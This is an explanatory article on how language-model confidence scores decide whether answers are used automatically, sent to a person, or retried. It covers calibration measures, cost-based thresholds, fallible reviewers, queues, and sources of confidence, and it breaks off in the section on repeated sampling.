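# When a language model's confidence decides whether a person reviews its work or an agent tries again: legal, medical and agent systems

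## What does it mean for a confidence score to decide who checks the work?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a machine-learning system's answer is correct or that its action will succeed. Some systems built on large language models use the score to choose what happens next. If the score is high, the answer is used without review. If it is low, the case goes to a person or, where the model works as an agent that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, the agent tries again. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the drawbacks of the alternatives: an agent that acts on every answer lets all its errors through, and an agent that waits for a reviewer to check every answer can work no faster than the reviewers do.

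Suppose a company wants to know which of its 2,000 supply contracts the customer can end without giving a reason. The model reads a termination clause and answers that the customer may leave on 60 days' notice. A scoring step, which may be another question to the same model or a small program trained for the purpose, gives the answer a confidence score of 0.93. The company has set a threshold of 0.90, and the system handles a case automatically only if the score is at least that high. This answer therefore enters the company's records without a lawyer reading the clause. The next contract has two amendments that contradict each other. The model's answer scores 0.71, so the system escalates the case, meaning that it sends the case to a person. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a similar commercial use, which applies thresholds to correctness and relevance scores to reduce the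 human effort of reviewing answers about contracts.

A prescription request can go through the same process with a different threshold. A patient asks to renew a blood-pressure drug, the model proposes approval, and the score is again 0.93. The clinic has set its threshold at 0.98, so a doctor reviews the request. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be compared with the burden of a review. With an agent buying a train ticket on a website, the system can also order a retry. Suppose the agent presses the payment button, the site returns an ambiguous page, and the confidence that the purchase went through is 0.40. On a retry, the agent opens the list of bookings and pays again only if the ticket is missing. If the score stays low, the system can escalate to the traveller.

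This choice of a next step is called routing. With an agent, the designer must also decide whether the confidence score refers to one step or to the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that even when the confidence in each step is exactly right, multiplying those confidences can misstate the chance that the whole task succeeds, because errors at different steps may depend on one another.

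Many systems send cases to people without using a confidence score. A clinic may require a doctor's signature on every opioid request, and a bank may hold every agent payment above a certain sum for review. These fixed rules don't depend on an estimate of correctness, so their success or failure isn't evidence about how well confidence scores work.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score has good calibration when its numbers agree with frequencies: of the answers with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten are correct. In symbols,

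P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. Discrimination concerns order alone. It is the degree to which correct answers score higher than wrong ones, whatever the numbers happen to be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures need only two things for each case, the confidence and a judgement of whether the answer was right.

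Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The tester sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k and N the number in all. A perfect result is 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading than its name suggests: draw one correct and one wrong case at random, and AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence,

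AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

with c⁺ and c⁻ for the two confidences and ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals the calibration error (reliability), minus a term for how well the confidence scores separate easy cases from hard ones (resolution), plus a term that depends only on the overall share of correct answers (uncertainty).

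Two hypothetical scoring methods show how far the measures can diverge. A model answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. One method gives every case a score of 0.80. The other gives 0.60 to each of the 80 correct answers and 0.55 to each of the 20 wrong ones.

| | 0.80 on every case | 0.60 if correct, 0.55 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Cases used at a threshold of 0.90 | none | none |
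| Best split that any threshold allows | all 100 or none | 80 used, all correct; 20 escalated |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since eight in ten of the answers marked 0.80 are correct, but it cannot identify which cases a person should check. Any threshold up to 0.80 lets all 20 errors through, and any higher one sends all 100 cases to a person. The score with two values ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated. It gives 0.60 to answers that are always correct and 0.55 to answers that are always wrong, so with each value in its own bin, its ECE is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.43. Putting both values in one bin would compare an average confidence of 0.59 with an accuracy of 0.80 and give an ECE of 0.21 for the same scores. This is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on binning choices that testers rarely justify. The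 Brier score is also slightly better for the constant score than for the score with two values.

An operator who trusted the scores and set the threshold at 0.90 would escalate every case under either method. With the two-valued score, the operator could lower the threshold to 0.58, which separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, or use a lookup table that changes 0.60 to 1 and 0.55 to 0, which would also fix the calibration completely. No lookup table can make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue more generally that a correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same cases at the top, so the sorting gets no better or worse. When they applied temperature scaling, a common correction, to image classifiers,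 the calibration error fell but the sorting hardly changed.

Routing therefore needs discrimination to sort the cases and calibration to place the threshold. Researchers disagree about which deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result reported with a calibration figure and consider AUROC less useful for deployment. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend putting measures of discrimination first. For routing, Yona and colleagues seem to be right, because an operator with enough graded past cases can find the 0.58 threshold by trial, which amounts to calibrating the score at the one point that matters. Without such cases, though, a score that only ranks doesn't show where to set the threshold.

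Real scores resemble both of the invented ones. Alves and Vermeersch tested several methods on 10,705 answers from a small language model with two billion parameters, about 80% of them correct. When they prompted the model to state its own confidence, the ECE was low, at 0.07, but the answers received only eight distinct values and the ranking was close to chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of about 0.88. A buyer comparing Brier scores would have chosen the wrong method, because the stated confidence scored slightly better, at 0.15 against the classifier's 0.16. However, nearly all the questions came from a single reading-comprehension dataset, and on the 164 questions from other sources, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.62.

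Other tests show the same split between calibration and discrimination. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 judgements by 13 models, and average confidence differed by only 0.005 between correct and incorrect judgements. In 21 of the 52 model-dataset pairings, the model was on average more confident when wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite fault, strong discrimination with a high ECE, across several model families. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark on high-stakes subjects, the methods that ranked answers best were not the best calibrated. Developers' own documents seldom include such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration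 results.

### The risk-coverage curve

An operator wants to know how much work the system can take over and how many errors it will make. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Both change with the confidence threshold, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

The curve plots selective risk on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis, with cases ranked from most to least confident. At the highest threshold, the system handles only the few most confident cases, which puts it at the far left of the curve. Lowering the threshold adds cases and moves it to the right, until the system handles everything and the selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate. For the model with 80 correct answers in 100, every curve ends at a risk of 0.20, whichever score ranks the cases.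 With a perfect ranking, the risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 0.80, when the correct answers run out. It then rises as 1 − 0.80/coverage, reaching 0.11 at a coverage of 0.90. A constant score only lets the system handle all the cases or none, and choosing cases at random to reach the coverages in between would give a flat line at 0.20. Useful scores produce curves between the flat line and the perfect one. If some of the most confident answers are wrong, the curve starts above zero, and a stricter threshold may escalate many correct answers without removing the errors.

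Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence score has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the system has to withhold 52% of the correct answers, which leaves it answering roughly 40 questions in every 100. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still withholds about 28% of the correct answers, and getting that share below 5% takes an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The simulation assumes one particular spread of scores, so the percentages will vary by task. Alves and Vermeersch measured the same trade-off on real answers. At a threshold of 0.50, their trained classifier let through 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of everything it let through was correct. Applying the same threshold to the model's stated confidence let through almost every answer, and 82%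 of those were correct, barely better than the 80% the model got right with no threshold.

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish designs that fix the acceptable risk and maximize coverage from designs that fix the coverage and minimize risk. A clinic with a firm limit on errors needs the first kind. A legal team that can read only 300 of its 2,000 contracts has in effect fixed coverage at 0.85 and must accept the risk that goes with it. The risk-coverage curve also averages over everyone whose case the system handles. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite work by Jones and colleagues in which withholding uncertain answers raised overall accuracy but could also widen the gap between social groups.

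### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow set out the best possible rule for when a classifier should refuse a case. The classifier names the most probable class unless that probability falls below a threshold, in which case it rejects the input. Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, but in practice developers estimate them from data, so the rule depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, cautions that the rule is not appropriate when the estimates are inexact.

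*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) set out selective classification in its present form, with a classifier, a selection function that accepts or rejects each case, and a trade-off between coverage and risk. It also showed that, for some common types of classifier, guaranteeing zero errors can require rejecting every case. A later method, from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead lets the user set an acceptable error rate and rejects as many cases as needed to stay within it with high probability.

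All of this work ignores what happens to a case after the system abstains, that is, gives no answer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that somebody usually has to decide in the end, and that this person makes mistakes too. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They proposed learning to defer, in which the system learns from past decisions where the human is strong or weak and uses that to choose who decides. The older reject option is the special case in which the human does equally well on every input.

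Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), train two functions for this purpose, a classifier and a "rejector" that picks who should predict. If all errors are equally bad and a review costs nothing, the ideal rejector follows a short rule: send the case to the person when

P(person correct | case) ≥ P(model correct | case)

Suppose the model's confidence in a diagnosis is 0.70 and the doctor on duty gets 60% of such cases right. The model should keep the case. If its confidence is 0.90 and the doctor is right 95% of the time, the case should go to the doctor. A single confidence threshold of 0.80 would wrongly send the first case to the doctor and leave the second with the model.

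The rule also requires the probability that the reviewer is right, which may be harder to estimate than the probability that the model is right because people's accuracy changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions proved right and sends the expert fewer cases when that record worsens. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it made better use of the expert than a version that ignored time, though the experts in all three tests were simulated.

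## How sure must a model be before it acts without a person?

The threshold follows from two costs. Let c_w be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c_l the cost of having a person review a case, and suppose for the moment that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. A system that acts on an answer with probability p of being correct is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l every time. The system should therefore act when

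(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c_l / c_w

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost, provided that the confidence is perfectly calibrated. It is a version of Chow's rule, with the cost of a rejection expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 0.50; at four times it is 0.75, at ten times 0.90 and at fifty times 0.98. Any chosen threshold therefore implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has calculated it. A company that sets its threshold for contract clauses at 0.90 is treating a wrong entry as ten times as costly as a lawyer's review, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.98 is treating a wrong renewal as fifty times as costly as a doctor's review.

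One system may need several confidence thresholds because some of its errors are more serious than others. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of a program that reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, an error that matters far more than a wrong letter in a paragraph of text. If a review costs 5, a field where an error costs 1,000 needs a threshold of 0.995, and a field where an error costs 20 needs only 0.75.

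The formula also requires the harm of an error and the effort of a review to be measured in the same unit, and a clinic may be unwilling to express a missed diagnosis in minutes of a doctor's time. It can instead fix the selective risk or the coverage, the two designs that Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, which accepts a case if its expected loss is below a cut-off, rejects it if the loss is above, and where necessary decides at random for cases exactly at the cut-off. The clinic therefore still uses a threshold, but derives it from the risk or coverage it has chosen.

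### Reviewers who make mistakes

Let e be the share of reviewed cases that are wrong after the review, either because the reviewer missed the model's error or because the reviewer changed a correct answer. Escalating now costs c_l + e × c_w, and the system should act when

(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l + e × c_w, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − e − c_l / c_w

Fallible reviewers therefore lower the threshold by exactly their error rate. Lonkar derives the same condition and adds that if the right-hand side is zero or less, no answer is worth reviewing, however doubtful. If reviews are free, c_l drops out and the condition becomes, in effect, Mozannar and Sontag's rule that the model keeps a case when it is more likely than the person to be right.

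Treating e as a fixed number is a simplification. A reviewer who only checks the model's answers, and never spoils a correct one, can leave errors behind only where the model made them. If such a reviewer misses a share m of the model's errors, then e = m × (1 − p), and the threshold becomes

p ≥ 1 − c_l / ((1 − m) × c_w)

With a cost ratio of 20, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.92 if the reviewer misses four errors in ten. The value chosen for this miss rate, m, matters because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias.

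### A thousand invoices

For example, a company might use a model to read invoices. If a clerk's review costs 5 and an uncaught error costs 100, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. In a batch of 1,000 invoices, the model's confidence is 0.99 for 700, and 99% of those answers are right. Its confidence is 0.96 for the other 300, but only 85% of those are right.

Both stated values are above 0.95, so a company that trusts them acts on all 1,000 answers. It lets through 7 errors among the 700 and 45 among the 300, at a cost of 5,200. Having clerks review every answer would have cost 5,000, so the company would have done better to ignore the confidence score. If it knew the true accuracy of each group, it would act on the 700 and review the 300, paying 700 for the remaining errors and 1,500 for the reviews, or 2,200 in total.

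| Policy | Cost if reviewers never err | Cost if reviewers err on 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the stated confidence (act on all 1,000) | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Review everything | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Route on true accuracy (act on 700, review 300) | 2,200 | 3,100 |

If reviewers err on 3% of cases, the threshold drops to 0.92. Reviewing everything becomes the most expensive policy because of the 700 easy invoices. The model gets 7 of them wrong, while the clerks would get 21 wrong, so the company would pay 3,500 for reviews that add 14 errors. On the 300 hard invoices, review cuts the errors from 45 to 9 and is still worth its price. Trusting the stated confidence still costs 5,200 because no clerk sees any of the cases under that policy.

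This change in ranking doesn't depend on the 3% figure, because reviewing everything is already the worst policy when clerks err on more than 0.2% of cases. It also doesn't depend on clerks spoiling correct answers. If their only mistake is missing four in ten of the model's errors, reviewing everything costs 7,080 and routing on true accuracy costs 4,000.

The confidence in this example is well calibrated by the usual measure, with an ECE of 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.033, lower than that of either method Alves and Vermeersch tested. The error still causes harm because the 300 hard invoices have a true accuracy below the threshold and a stated confidence above it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that overstating confidence by a constant amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. The overstatement for these invoices is 0.11, so the threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.84, which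 their accuracy of 0.85 exceeds. Raising the threshold on the stated score to 0.97 would fix this.

### When reviewers can take only so many cases

So far, a clerk has been available for every case below the threshold. Suppose the clerks can review only 100 of the 1,000 invoices. The company should give them 100 of the hard ones. Each of those reviews costs 5 and, if the clerks never err, prevents errors worth 15 on average, so the total falls from 5,200 to 4,200. To choose these invoices, the company only needs to know that the model makes more errors on the ones with the lower score. It doesn't need to know that a score of 0.96 really means 0.85. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the same point about any fixed number of reviews, that the ranking is enough and calibration isn't required.

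Calibration matters again when the clerks can check more invoices than are worth checking, because the ranking alone doesn't show where to stop. If they could check 600 invoices and the company used all of that capacity, they would check 300 easy ones at a cost of 5 each to prevent errors worth 1 each, and the total cost would rise from 2,200 to 3,400.

Ranking cases better can reduce how many a person must review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of 136 patients a clinician should check after a model had worked out their successive courses of treatment. To bring the remaining error rate down to 5%, the clinician had to review 112 patients (82%) in random order, 84 (62%) if the order followed the model's own confidence, and 63 (46%) if it followed a separate score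 that the study calls evidence-calibrated confidence.

The most doubtful answers aren't always the best use of a reviewer's time. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for ranking answers by the chance of an error, multiplied by its seriousness and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, and divided by the cost of the review. They built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Their formula and a ranking by risk alone caught almost the same number of wrong answers, about 40% of them. However, about 43 of the errors caught by the risk ranking had a clear correction in the source documents, compared with 102 for the formula. This gain comes partly from the scoring, which gives no credit for blocking a wrong answer that nobody can correct. The formula also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because the researchers had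 assigned their highest severity to a type of error that is hard to correct. No human reviewer took part, so the test shows that the two rankings select different errors, but not which selection would help a real team more.

A limit on reviews can also conflict with a limit on errors. If people review 100 of the 1,000 invoices and catch every error in them, 37 errors remain, so a company that can tolerate only 20 cannot meet both limits at any threshold. In that case, Lonkar would not let the system act without a person, and warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

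The timing of cases also matters, because a workload that reviewers can handle over a month may still overwhelm them on a given day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore defines capacity for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can deal with them, a queue forms, and escalating one more case delays those behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, added this congestion to the theory of deferral, which had assumed a fixed penalty for each referral and an immediate reply.

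Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out what a queue does to the threshold. The formula keeps its shape, but the cost of a review now includes the extra waiting that the case causes:

threshold = 1 − (review cost + expected cost of added delay) / error cost

The threshold therefore falls as the backlog grows. If the queue at the invoice company grows until each new referral causes delays worth 11, the threshold falls to 1 − 16/100 = 0.84, and the hard invoices, at 0.85, no longer go to a clerk. No invoices go to a clerk when the queue is full. In simulations on mathematics and medical exam questions, a method that took account of the queue did much better than one that ignored it whenever reviews were slower than one per round, but no better when each review was finished before the next question. The model assumes that the experts are always right,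 but a tired team with a long queue is likely to make some mistakes.

The same paper points out that any system that learns its threshold from reviews gets no feedback on the cases it handles automatically. If the company believes that a stated confidence of 0.96 is good enough, it stops reviewing those invoices and never finds out that 15% are wrong. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy at each confidence level until enough reviews have come back, so the system escalates more cases at the start.

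### Where language models place the threshold themselves

The threshold discussed so far is one that an operator sets. Many agents instead decide for themselves whether to proceed or ask, which leaves the threshold implicit in the model's behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set out to measure this implicit threshold in eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

The study used four main tasks with recorded outcomes: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, was a side test. The models escalated most of its cases whatever information they had. None of the tasks is legal or medical, and each is a choice between two options.

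Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, usually with the help of a "signal", a sentence reporting how well a simple statistical rule predicts such cases (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). In the second, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the signal and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They then fitted a straight line to the points and took the accuracy at which it crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

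| Model | Implicit threshold | Ratio of error cost to review cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The last column applies the threshold formula to the measured values. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano. The percentages are approximate because several of the escalation curves went up and down, and a straight line fits them poorly. These prompts also gave no costs, so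 no model's threshold was wrong in itself. In practice, though, an operator who swaps one model for another may change the threshold by 38 percentage points without knowing it.

The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's implied estimate of its own accuracy by finding the point on its earlier curve with the same escalation rate. This implied accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while average real accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% against a true 78%, but its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. These indirect estimates assume that a model applies the same threshold with and without a signal, so a model that escalates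 less for some other reason would look overconfident.

To test whether instructions could correct the threshold, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They then counted how often each model made the better choice given the accuracy in the signal. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering.

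| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so the gain disappeared. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the higher-cost choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt gave the accuracy and the cost ratio, and the correct decision required only a multiplication.

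Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, seemed to solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtract the accuracy given by the signal from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model then made the right choice in every trial for eleven of the twelve combinations of task and wording, including all those on film ratings, a task left out of its training. In the twelfth it scored 98.3%, and the one error the paper describes was a case where acting and escalating cost exactly the same.

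That result is little evidence that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong. The prompt supplied the accuracy, and the researchers used the same figure to grade the decision, so a formula would also have scored 100%. When they removed the figure from the prompt, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed its template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

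Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability to decide when to escalate. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so almost any estimate of its own accuracy leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold of 75% falls among the real accuracies and the right decision depends on the case. There the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the cost ratio but not to estimate its own accuracy. Estimating accuracy is the harder part for a deployed system, because a contract or a prescription request doesn't state how often the model gets such cases right.

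### Applying the threshold outside the model

Other experiments have tested whether models apply a stated threshold to their own answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave eleven models questions in mathematics, science and medicine, allowed them to abstain, and announced penalties for wrong answers of up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern in ten models. They then used a fixed rule to decide whether each model should answer, by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the rule improved every model's average score under heavy penalties. But every score stayed below zero, the score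 for abstaining on every question, because the models' stated confidence was far too high on these questions.

Newer models may respond more to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90 they too scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Moon's own tests on smaller open models suggest caution in interpreting such a rise, because those models reacted to the prompt's wording and hardly at all to the number. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

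Moon also found that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded noticeably to the threshold when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was correct. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 increased their abstention by only about three percentage points. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds gave erratic results. After training at 0.50 and 0.90, it answered 31% of questions at 0.50 but only 17% at an unfamiliar threshold of 0.30, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected this, but a harmless request to keep replies to a few words made the model answer 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, when its training should have led it to decline almost all of them.

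Training works better for a single fixed threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with rewards for correct answers and a fixed penalty for wrong ones. With a penalty of 10, its errors on hard mathematics problems fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while it abstained on about a third of them. A model trained to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt responded only weakly. An operator could use the fixed-penalty model if the seriousness of errors never changed, but would have to train a new model if it did.

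It is more practical to have ordinary software compare the confidence with the threshold, because software can apply any threshold exactly and the operator can change it in a moment. The model gives the answer, a separate step scores its confidence, and the threshold is set from the operator's costs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on one model, Qwen3-14B, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Training the model to decide when to abstain brought no consistent gain. They also trained a separate scorer to judge the model's answers and applied the threshold outside the model. On trivia questions, this raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk (the error rate among those answers) from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a calibrated version of the model's own confidence.

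An outside threshold still depends on accurate confidence scores. On a second set of questions, the scorer of Terven and colleagues did worse than always abstaining would have. Moon got the same result with a threshold of 0.75 after calibrating the scores on common trivia and applying them to a set that included questions about obscure subjects. In both cases, as with the 300 invoices, the system kept using scores that had been accurate for a different kind of case.

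## Where does the confidence number come from, and how is a threshold tested before use?

An operator can get a confidence score in five main ways, which differ in price and in the access to the model they require. Access matters because many companies can use a model only through a commercial interface that accepts and returns text.

| Source of the score | Cost | Does it work through a commercial interface? |
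|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing, since the model computes them anyway | Only if the provider releases them |
| Verbalised confidence | A few more words of output | Yes |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Often 10 to 20 extra answers per question, plus a comparison of their meanings | Yes |
| Probe on the model's internal state | Graded cases for training, then almost nothing per answer | No |
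| Training that rewards accurate confidence | A training run on questions with checkable answers | Anyone can use the trained model, but normally only its developer can train it |

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve directly as the score. For a longer answer y to a question x, the probability of the whole text is the product over its T tokens:

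p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.36. To compare answers of different lengths, developers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. In this example, the root is 0.98.

Neither number is the probability that the answer is true. A model may divide its probability between "60 days' notice" and "notice of 60 days", so each gets a low probability even when both are right. One remedy is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token for "yes". *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2024) does this for free-form answers. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are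 significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, which could inflate the probability of "yes".

Token probabilities also tend to cluster near 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense trace part of the problem to the later stages of training. Models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but further training on instructions and human ratings harms their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning can also make the score less useful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Zellinger and Thomson could reduce the error rate to zero by using the score to withhold enough of a model's direct answers. When the model reasoned first, the score helped little in choosing which answers to withhold.

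Zellinger and Thomson (2024) described token probabilities as widely available through commercial interfaces, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers often restrict them.

Verbalised confidence avoids the access problem because the operator only has to ask the model for a number. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt told each model to return the letter of its answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The method's usual fault is that models state the same few high values for nearly everything. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to training questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers had the same few high values as the right ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, nearly all the scores from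 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

When a model states the same confidence for many cases, the operator has little control over coverage. If 40% of cases share the value 0.95, raising the threshold past 0.95 sends all of them to a person. The stated number also depends on the wording of the request.

### Repeated samples and probes

A model that can answer a question correctly should give the same answer each time. An operator can turn this into a confidence score by asking the question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measuring how far the answers agree. If nine of ten answers put a contract's notice period at 60 days and one puts it at 30, the score is 0.9.

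Free-form answers rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy, a common version of the method, therefore uses a second model to group answers that imply one another, and then computes

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.33 for the nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. A high value means low confidence, and the operator still has to convert it into a probability.

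Generating the extra answers takes the most computation. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) drew 10 answers for each open question and 20 for each multiple-choice question in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*. The method fails when the model has a fixed misconception, because repeating the same wrong answer produces a high confidence score. Repetition also doesn't reveal a fault in the input, such as a missing page of the contract.

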